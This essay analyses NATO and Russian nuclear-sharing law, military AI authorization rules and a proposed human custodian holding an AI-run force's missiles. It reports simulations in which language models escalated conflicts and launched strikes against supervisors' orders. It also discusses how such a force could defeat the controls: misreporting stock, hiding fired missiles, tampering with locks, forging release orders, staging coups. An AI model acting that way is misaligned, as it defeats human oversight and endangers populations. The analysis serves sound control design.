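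The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article I forbids its nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Article II forbids the other members, including Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, from receiving them. Neither article mentions custody or training, and neither makes an exception for war.

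NATO argues that the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately worded the treaty so that it would not prohibit existing nuclear-sharing arrangements, which the Soviet Union knew about. The history broadly supports this. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons. In 1966 it made clear that it did not object to consultation, planning and training, which negotiators called "software". The United States assured the Soviet Union that it would never give up its veto over the use of American weapons.

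NATO also says that sharing involves no transfer in peacetime, because the bombs stay under American custody and control. This argument is stronger now than it was in the 1960s, when allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs. The bombs in the Netherlands are now kept in vaults that Americans control, so it is hard to say that the Dutch air force possesses them.

Over the past decade, Russia has repeatedly accused the United States and its allies of violating both articles. *Атомный призыв* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported a new warning from the foreign ministry in July that NATO's nuclear missions were undermining the treaty. At conferences to review the treaty, many non-aligned states have also called on the nuclear powers to stop sharing nuclear weapons under any kind of security arrangement.

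The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Bomb Training At Dutch Air Base* describes how the United States equips Dutch aircraft and trains Dutch pilots to use American nuclear bombs in war, while an American squadron has custody of the bombs. Critics object that this prepares a non-nuclear state to receive nuclear weapons, which the treaty was meant to prevent. But a pilot who has practised with a dummy bomb has received neither a weapon nor control over one. Russia is also in a weak position to object, since the Soviet Union accepted training during the treaty negotiations.

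The objection to a wartime handover is more serious. Alberque, who defends the legal basis of sharing, describes American custody as exclusive in peacetime and as a way to keep allies from the warheads "outside of conflict". In a conflict, the custodial squadron would give the bomb to an allied unit, and an allied pilot would fly away with it. Article I forbids transferring weapons as well as control over them, and the pilot would have the weapon even if, as one could argue, the president kept control by authorizing the strike.

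The United States holds that the treaty would no longer apply. In 1967 it told its allies, in written replies to their questions about the draft, that deploying weapons on allied territory involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and that at that point "the treaty would no longer be controlling". The reasoning is that the treaty exists to help avert nuclear war, so it has already failed in its purpose once a general war begins. American negotiators showed the replies to the Soviet Union, which did not object at the time.

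There are several difficulties with this position:

- A "decision to go to war" could cover much more than a general war. A limited conventional war might not defeat the treaty's purpose at all.
- The treaty already provides for emergencies. Under Article X, a member can withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice.
- The United States published the replies in July 1968, after dozens of countries had signed. A private understanding between Washington and Moscow is good evidence of what those two governments meant, but it is weaker evidence of what the others accepted.
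- In 1985 the members agreed on a declaration that spoke of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". Critics take this to include war.

NATO's case is much stronger than its critics' for peacetime but weaker for war. The alliance cannot rely on the peacetime argument alone, because allied nuclear aircraft have little military purpose unless the United States can eventually give its allies the bombs. The US Atomic Energy Act has the same gap between peacetime and war.

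Britain's return changes the legal question slightly because the treaty recognizes Britain as a nuclear-weapon state, so Article II does not stop it from receiving an American bomb. Article I still applies to the United States, because it bans transfers to any recipient.

### Russia's weapons in Belarus

Russia has set up a similar arrangement with Belarus, which gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. In June 2022 President Vladimir Putin promised Belarus missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but he said there was no need to match NATO by placing nuclear weapons there. He reversed this in March 2023, saying that the Americans had long deployed weapons with their allies and trained allied pilots, and that Russia would "do the same" without violating its obligations.

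Russia supplied Belarus with Iskander short-range missiles and arranged for Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Belarusian crews reportedly began training in Russia in early April 2023, and within about two weeks the Belarusian defence ministry released a video in which a pilot described his new nuclear role. Certifying an aircraft or unit for NATO's nuclear mission can take months or years, so either Russia's standards were much lower or the video came out well before the crews were ready.

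It is still unclear whether any Russian nuclear warheads are in Belarus. President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 that his country had "dozens". A depot near Asipovichy, in the centre of the country, has gained new layers of fencing, a rail transfer point and radiation monitors, all typical of a nuclear storage site. But as of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence that warheads or the Russian troops who look after them had arrived. Russia may intend to send them only in a crisis. In December 2025, Russia released a video of its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, operating in Belarus.

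Putin defends the arrangement with essentially the same argument NATO uses. If Russia can store warheads in Belarus and train Belarusian pilots without breaking the treaty, the United States can do the same in the Netherlands. Russia could still object to a wartime handover if it never intended to give a warhead to a Belarusian crew, but then it would have had no reason to prepare Belarusian aircraft to carry one.

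The 12th Main Directorate of Russia's defence ministry, which maintains and transports Russian nuclear weapons, would staff a storage site in Belarus, much as American squadrons do in NATO countries. Lukashenko has said both that he has a veto over the weapons and that "these are our weapons". Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch them on its own. A veto is more plausible for weapons on Belarusian aircraft, since Lukashenko could order the pilots to stay on the ground, but he could not give such an order to the Russian crew of a Russian missile.

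## Who must authorize force when militaries use AI

Armed forces now use AI to find targets, plan operations and guide weapons. Most government rules on this deal with authority, requiring a person to make or approve a decision. Few address who holds the weapon, so it usually stays with the force that will use it. Under NATO's nuclear arrangements, by contrast, an ally was supposed to need an American to hand over the bomb as well as an order to use it.

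### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress adopted a related principle in section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 covers the steps after that decision, so that a computer cannot turn a president's order into a launch without anyone acting on it.

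The Trump administration went further in May 2026 by promising to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for executing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize its targets. An operator who can stop the weapon but does not have to approve anything is only "on the loop".

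Other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises:

| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| France, 2022 (jointly with Britain and the United States) | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| China, 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapon systems, "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
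| India, 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement, with strict oversight by the highest leaders |

Pakistan also supports the principle. But these governments have not agreed on what AI may do in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce their promises. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

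The promises also do little about AI's influence on what leaders believe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, supports leaving the launch decision to humans but considers this the easier part of the problem. He worries about AI in the intelligence systems, sensors and conventional forces that feed into nuclear decisions. An error there could spread between systems, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much. A president might then order a strike because of a warning without knowing that AI had helped produce it. A custodian who checked that the order was valid would not stop the strike, because the order would be valid.

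None of these commitments specifies who should hold the weapons. Section 1638 comes closest, because under it a person has to act, and that person can refuse. But for most nuclear weapons, that person belongs to the force that already has them. The American bombs at allied bases have separate custodians because of the Atomic Energy Act and the stockpile agreements rather than any rule about AI.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

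The main American rule for other weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that choose their own targets while an operator watches and can intervene fall between the two.

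All of these weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase does not mean constant control, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon could go ahead, but the directive still did not forbid anyone to develop or deploy autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported.

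The United States does not appear to have used this freedom to deploy fully autonomous weapons for attack. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that it had, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

The directive is mainly a rule about authority, but it also affects how companies design weapons. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether the drone should attack. If the software really prevents an attack without that approval, it works a little like a permissive action link, except that the operator belongs to the unit that has the drone. According to the article, only policy keeps some capable weapons from choosing their own targets. A commander could remove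 that restriction without needing anything from outside the force.

The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year. No new text seems to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

### Speed and lost communications

Requiring human approval gives a person a chance to notice a problem before anyone is hurt. Shanahan stresses moral judgement and an understanding of context, and warns that several AI systems working together may behave in ways nobody predicted. He also argues that machines can never replicate human reasoning or common sense, which is a much riskier claim, but the case for approval does not depend on it. Even if an AI system had better judgement than the average officer, a single fault could cause the same mistake in thousands of weapons. Requiring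 approval also identifies someone who is responsible for the attack.

The first military objection to tight authorization requirements is that they slow decisions. Leaders who plan to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide, and a crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may have less. Speed matters much less for a planned strike on a fixed target. Shanahan notes that even in a nuclear crisis, leaders may have days or weeks.

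The other objection, which Lemnitzer raised against coded locks in 1962, is that communications fail in war. A drone that needs permission just before it attacks can't attack if the enemy jams its radio, which gives the enemy a reason to jam it. In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that reportedly can find, choose and attack targets without radio contact.

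A person can also authorize an attack before the drone loses contact. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators selected the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight, pick out targets and explode on impact after losing the signal. Lost communications are therefore a strong objection to requiring last-moment approval, but a weaker one to requiring a person to choose the targets.

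Early approval becomes less reliable as time passes, especially if the target can move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a group of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if they hit something else. A time limit and a small search area would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, but more tanks would escape.

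### Attempts at binding rules

In 2026 many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the vote as a sign of broad support for international controls. The next step was a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations a year for the next two years, with a draft agreement by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier.

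By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". But members of the convention decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it.

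A treaty might not have changed who holds the weapons. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of prohibiting the *use* of fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Under a ban on use alone, a country could still keep drones capable of choosing their own targets, as long as it did not let them do so. Inspectors would find it hard to check compliance with a ban on owning such drones, because the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be a software setting.

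In mid-2026 a U.S. Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Panel approval is only an early step toward making the rules law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic tried to limit military use of AI through a contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.

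Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
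- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by early September.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026). The other, narrower case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under that law by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk.

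On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear it, so the September ruling stands for now. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

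Both sides had a reasonable concern. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and Anthropic does not, so it is fair to ask why a company should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because a Pentagon directive allows them and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

Anthropic's contractual limits resembled the American promise to Britain about cruise missiles. They gave Anthropic a right to object, but a contract cannot physically stop a military from using software it already has. Anthropic's main leverage was that it could refuse to supply Claude on other terms, and the Pentagon responded by removing Claude. The United States had a much stronger position with its NATO allies because most of them had no other source of nuclear warheads, whereas the Pentagon can buy AI models from several companies.

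### A rule about possession

Trump's June 2026 order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, contains the clearest exception to the pattern of regulating only authority. It requires military and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that American forces depend on. The agencies must also make sure that neither can disable or degrade such a system, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

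This rule covers what outsiders can physically do as well as what they may do, but it works in the opposite direction from nuclear custody. It is meant to leave private suppliers with no control over the systems the military uses. This is understandable, since a supplier with an off switch could leave troops without a system in the middle of a battle, and a hacker might find the same switch.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That interpretation is broader than the memorandum's wording, because a company can have a contractual right to object without being able to switch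 anything off. But after the dispute with Anthropic, a supplier would be unwise to rely on that distinction.

The ban applies to companies and adversaries, so it would not stop the government from giving one of its own agencies custody of weapons that an AI-run force operates. The Pentagon's current plans point towards concentrating control instead. It intends to combine its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission includes working with industry to build drones and leading the department in autonomous warfare. Its planners aim to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect the defense secretary to delegate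 powers he already has.

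## A separate custodian for an AI-run force

The rules on military AI mostly limit what a force may do with the weapons it has. A government could also withhold the weapons themselves, as the United States did with its NATO allies. This would matter most for an AI-run force, a military organization in which AI systems make most planning and operating decisions. The force would plan, train, and operate the launchers and aircraft. A separate body led by people would hold the force's most dangerous munitions and release them only on a government order it had itself verified.

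No country appears to have an AI-run force yet. A country that did would face at least three risks. The AI systems might do something the government never intended, an outsider might break into them, or one of the country's leaders might turn them against the rest of the government. A custodian would help with the first two as long as nobody could deceive or overpower it. It would help much less with the third, because the leader might have the right to give the custodian orders.

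There is some evidence for the first worry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two sets of simulations in which language models made military or foreign policy decisions for a country. In the earlier set, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. The later set tested 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. Companies have since replaced these models, and nobody was in danger, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would handle real missiles. But in such a simulation, the model's decision is enough to launch a weapon. A custodian would add a step that the model does not control.

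### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The closest example of a custodian in the review is a group of proposals from the 1940s, including the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations. Under these proposals, countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organization that controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

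A custodian inside one country does not need a rival's agreement, but it could fail for a similar reason. If it belonged to one branch of the armed forces or one political faction, the other branches or factions would have little incentive to leave their weapons with it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, he found that cooperation depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Sharing a complex safety device takes close technical work, which can expose secrets. Ding applied this finding to the idea of "Permissive Action Links for AI". RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also uses cooperation with Moscow on nuclear locks as a precedent, but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer might also make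 it more capable. It suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting. Custody might be fairly easy to discuss, since a country can explain who guards its missiles without revealing how its AI works.

Other researchers have proposed ways to divide control within a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, who may refuse. Military AI loyal to one person would remove that obstacle. The paper proposes that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could go through the normal hierarchy of officers or need approval from several senior people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. It also proposes several independent suppliers and a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

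The off-switch is the closest of these measures to a nuclear lock. However, a locked weapon stays unusable if the unlock code does not arrive, while a weapon with an off-switch keeps working if the shutdown signal does not arrive. Someone who wanted to misuse a weapon with an off-switch would only need to block that signal.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a command system in which AI models produce analysis and options but cannot trigger an attack. State-owned software checks their output, and designated people or institutions must approve any serious action. Wei and Shu have not tested the design, which is mainly meant to stop commercial suppliers from gaining influence over military decisions. The design separates analysis from authority but does not change who holds the weapons. If the force already had armed missiles, a flaw that let its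 software reach the launch controls directly would bypass every approval.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that AI companies set up separate bodies to oversee the AI systems they use internally and limit who can access those systems. The recommendations draw partly on the rules for dangerous organisms, chemicals and pesticides. The oversight bodies would supervise the AI but would not hold anything it needed to do harm.

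None of these works proposes that a separate body hold an AI-run force's munitions. The design below is a new application of the NATO cases, and nobody has tried it.

### An example with 200 missiles

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 200 long-range missiles and wants 20 of them ready to fire within minutes. The custodian keeps 180 in its depots and issues 20 to the AI-run force, which loads them on its launchers. Every missile has a coded lock, and the force does not have the codes.

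One day the government decides to fire 12 of the stored missiles in a planned strike, leaving the 20 on alert where they are:

1. **Storage.** Until then, the 12 missiles are in bunkers some distance from the force's bases. The custodian has its own guards, lorries and communications, much as the congressional inspectors demanded for American custodians in 1961. The force has trained with dummies.
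2. **Order.** The government sends a mission order to the force and a separate release order to the custodian. The release order gives the number of missiles, the unit that should receive them and the time at which the order expires.
3. **Verification.** Custodial officers check the release order against codes that the force has never seen. They then contact the government themselves and ask a second official to confirm it. A message from the force saying that the government has approved the strike counts for nothing.
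4. **Handover.** The custodian drives the missiles to the launch unit and records their serial numbers. It unlocks those 12 only when they are on the launchers and the order is still in force.
5. **Return.** The force fires seven missiles before the government calls off the strike. The custodian collects the other five, looks for signs of tampering, changes their codes and puts them back in storage. It now has 173 missiles, and the country has 193.

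Before the strike, storage protected 180 of the 200 missiles. The other 20 were already on the force's launchers, so if the force had turned against the government that morning, only the locks would have kept it from firing them. A custodian posted beside the launchers might have been able to do little more than report it.

Locks are also likely to be weaker against an AI-run force than against a rogue pilot, because the force might have great technical skill, a workshop and several months. The lock on each alert missile would therefore need to disable the missile if anyone tampered with the lock.

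The 20 missiles on alert are the weak point, so their number matters more than the percentage in storage. Cutting it from 20 to 5 would raise the share in storage only from 90 to 97.5 per cent, but a disloyal force could reach three-quarters fewer missiles at once. The government should choose the number assuming that the locks might fail.

The custodian would also have to decide which missiles to put on alert. If it replaced all 20 every month, the force would handle the entire stock within ten months and could tamper with any of it. If the same 20 stayed on alert permanently, the force would never touch the other 180, but it would have years to study the locks on those 20. As a compromise, the custodian could rotate alert duty among 40 missiles and inspect each one carefully when it came back.

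In a crisis, the government might want to move another 100 missiles to the force so that an enemy could not destroy them in their depots. That would leave only 80 in storage, where the force could not use them. The custodian could keep the 100 locked after handing them over. But they would then depend on the same locks as the first 20, at the time when the government had most reason to worry about a mistake.

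The depots need protection too. NATO's custodians ultimately relied on the host's wish to remain an American ally. An AI-run force that had already turned on its government would have no such alliance to lose, and it would probably defeat human guards in a battle. It might still need people to supply fuel, electricity and spare parts.

The custodian could still stop the force from using the missiles if it disabled them in time. Suppose the force would need three hours to reach a depot and break in. Three teams, each taking two minutes per missile to remove a vital part, could disable all 180 in two hours. They would then have an hour to destroy the parts or drive them away. This works only if the custodian notices the attack at once and its officers already have permission to act. Keeping the parts at a different site from the start would be safer, but every release would take longer.

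### Why the two checks must be independent

The custodian in the example checks a code and then contacts a second official. If each check accepts 1 per cent of false orders and the two are independent, one false order in 10,000 passes both.

Now suppose that the code and the confirmation travel over the same communications system. An intruder who controls that system can send a false code and then answer the custodian's call. Whenever one check fails, the other fails too, so the second check adds work without stopping any more false orders, and one in 100 still gets through.

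Real checks would probably share some weaknesses but not all of them:

| Share of each check's failures that come from a common cause | How often a false order passes both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One-tenth | About 1 in 925 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap between the checks' failures accounts for most of the false orders that get through. When one-tenth of the failures have a common cause, that cause lets one false order in 1,000 past both checks, while their separate failures coincide on only about one in 12,000. Halving each check's separate failures would reduce the share of false orders that get through only from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 980, so the custodian would do far better to find and remove the common cause.

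The gap widens with repeated attempts. After 100 false orders, the chance that at least one has passed is about 1 per cent with independent checks and about 63 per cent with a shared system. An AI-run force could make many attempts with little effort and might learn from each rejection, making later attempts more dangerous. A custodian that received one false order should therefore stop accepting orders on that channel until it knew who had sent the false one.

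Shared software is harder to notice than a shared cable, which is easy to find on a diagram. Forethought points out that military AI systems built by several companies could still have a single point of failure if all the companies had used AI from the same developer. If the custodian screened its messages with the same model the force used, one hidden flaw could affect both. Choosing another developer would help, though two models trained on similar data may share some blind spots.

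The custodian should also be able to work without AI. Wei and Shu want military AI models to be replaceable, so that a command system can switch to another model or continue in a reduced form. They accept that shutting down whenever a model is unavailable may be safer than carrying on without checks, but consider it a serious military weakness. A custodian's reduced form could consist of printed codes, two officers and a telephone line that the force does not use. This would be slow, but moving the missiles by lorry also takes time.

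### What a physical count can prove

An AI-run force would tell its government how ready it was, what it had practised and which weapons it had. People might be unable to check most of this, especially if the force worked much faster than they did, but they could count the missiles in person.

If the force reports 20 missiles on alert and the custodian finds 19, the report is wrong. The discrepancy may be a lie or a clerical error, but people can see that it needs explaining without understanding the AI. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear arms control works because trained outsiders can take physical measurements and compare them with an objective standard. They see no equivalent for AI systems. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. A custodian's count would provide at least one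 physical measurement.

Counting requires some care because a missile casing might be empty. The force in the example has dummies for training, so it could easily leave one on a launcher and hide the real missile. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. A custodian could also use neutron measurements to check nuclear warheads, and could use seals, weights and internal inspections for other munitions.

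Fired missiles are harder to account for. The force in the example received 12, returned five and reported firing seven. The numbers add up, but they would also add up if the force had fired six and hidden one. The custodian needs evidence of each launch that does not come from the force, perhaps from a satellite or from radar that another organization runs. Without it, every strike would give the force a chance to build up a secret stock.

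An accurate count of the custodian's 200 missiles also cannot show that the force has no others, because the custodian knows only about weapons delivered to it. Forethought warns that an automated factory for general-purpose drones or robots might switch quickly and discreetly to making weapons, and recommends overseeing factories according to what they could make.

The government also can't tell from the count what the force plans to do. A force that reports its missiles correctly for five years may be honest, or it may do so only because it knows the custodian checks. Its record is good evidence about its future missile reports but much weaker evidence about anything that nobody counts. The government would learn more by sometimes checking other reports without warning, such as those on fuel use or where vehicles had been.

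### Where the analogy breaks down

Custody suits weapons that are separate objects, keep well in storage and are easy to count. It is also much more practical for weapons that a force rarely needs. Nuclear warheads meet all these conditions, and long-range missiles come close.

Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose objections Hatz collects, point out that AI is used throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed largely by private companies. These are strong objections to treating AI itself like a nuclear weapon, but they matter less when the custodian holds missiles and the force keeps the AI. They still matter when the main danger is software, or something the force could easily turn into a weapon.

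Software is the hardest case for a custodian, because a force that borrowed a program for attacking computer networks could copy it and then return the original. Forethought suggests recording an AI model's digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's contents, after training. Checking the fingerprint later would show whether anyone had changed the model, much as a seal does for a missile. The fingerprint cannot replace the count, however, because it does not show how many other copies exist.

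A custodian could hold cheap drones, but there may be too many to release one by one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists AI-enabled systems that armed forces already use, including Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Russia's Lancet, which crashes into its target. A force that used such drones all day would need constant handovers, and the custodians would soon approve them without much thought. The custodians could instead hold only the explosive charges, as NATO's custodians held arming plugs. But a force with a workshop could make a simple charge much more easily than a nuclear warhead.

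Ordinary vehicles cause a similar problem, since an army cannot keep its lorries in a bunker. They may also be enough for a coup. According to Forethought, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. An AI-run force with a few dozen armed robots might seize a capital while all 200 missiles stayed in their bunkers. The custodian would have limited how much the force could destroy but would not have prevented the coup.

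Some weapons have to work within seconds, so the crew or computers of a ship under missile attack must already have interceptors and be free to fire them. A lock would not help, because it would have to stay open. Some defensive weapons, such as LOCUST, an American anti-drone laser listed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, have no missiles or shells for a custodian to hold back. For such weapons, a government would have to rely on limits on their range, their location and the kinds of target they could attack.

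The most serious difficulty arises when the AI-run force also provides the information people use to make decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned to recognize vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert, while commanders defer to faulty advice from an AI planner. They also warn that an autonomous border patrol could mistake warning shots for an attack and recommend firing back. If the government believed such a report and ordered a strike, both of the custodian's checks would work as intended, and the custodian would release the missiles to the force. The one-in-10,000 figure does not include this risk, because it covers only false orders.

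A custodian that tried to judge whether the strike was justified would need its own sensors and analysts, and would gradually become a second military headquarters. A more modest rule would require every release order to name an official who had checked the main evidence against a source outside the force. In a hurry, that official might sign without checking. Still, the rule would give the government a reason to maintain an independent source, which it would need anyway to find out whether the force was telling the truth.

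A custodian might also make leaders too confident. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner. A government that knew its missiles were locked away might give an AI-run force control of its drones, vehicles and intelligence earlier than it otherwise would, even though custody of the missiles would not protect it from any of those.

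### The custodian's own power

The custodian is meant to stop an AI-run force from gaining too much power, but holding the country's most dangerous weapons might give that power to the general who commands the custodian. The general could refuse to release missiles in a war, demand something in return for them or take sides in a coup.

The custodian would have no launchers, so it could withhold missiles but not fire them. The force could refuse to fire but could not obtain more missiles on its own. This resembles NATO's dual key, but it would offer little protection if the custodian's commander and the people who control the force were on the same side.

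The government could also divide custody between two bodies. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of turning corrupt in a given year and that neither affects the other. The result depends on how the government divides the job:

| Arrangement | Chance that corrupt custodians could unlock missiles | Missiles they could unlock | Chance that a corrupt custodian could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
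| One body has all 180 missiles and their codes | 1 in 100 | 180 | 1 in 100 |
| Two bodies each have 90 missiles and their codes | About 1 in 50 | 90, or 180 if both are corrupt | About 1 in 50, for at least half the missiles |
| One body has the missiles and another has the codes | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | About 1 in 50, for all the missiles |

Splitting the missiles equally between two custodians halves what one corrupt custodian could take, but doubles the number of custodians who might be corrupt. Giving the missiles to one body and the codes to another protects much better against misuse, but it lets either body block a legitimate release.

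Three code-holders could reduce that drawback if each held part of the code and any two parts were enough to make it work. If each had the same 1 per cent risk of being corrupt, there would be about a 3 in 10,000 chance that at least two were corrupt and could give the code away or withhold it. With a single code-holder, the chance would be 1 in 100. The body with the missiles could still block a release by itself, unless the government also divided the stock.

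All these figures again assume that each code-holder turns corrupt independently of the others. If the president appointed all three and could dismiss them, they might well turn corrupt together. To make that less likely, the president could appoint one, the legislature another and the courts the third. This would also offer some protection if the president ordered the force to attack political opponents. The order would pass any check on whether it was genuine, but the president's appointee could not unlock the missiles without help from one of the other two.

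Bringing in a second code-holder takes time. This hardly matters for the 180 missiles in storage, because loading and moving them already takes hours. But the government keeps the other 20 on alert so that it can fire them within minutes, and it might not be able to reach two code-holders during an attack. It would be tempted to give the codes to the force in advance, which would leave those 20 missiles with no protection.
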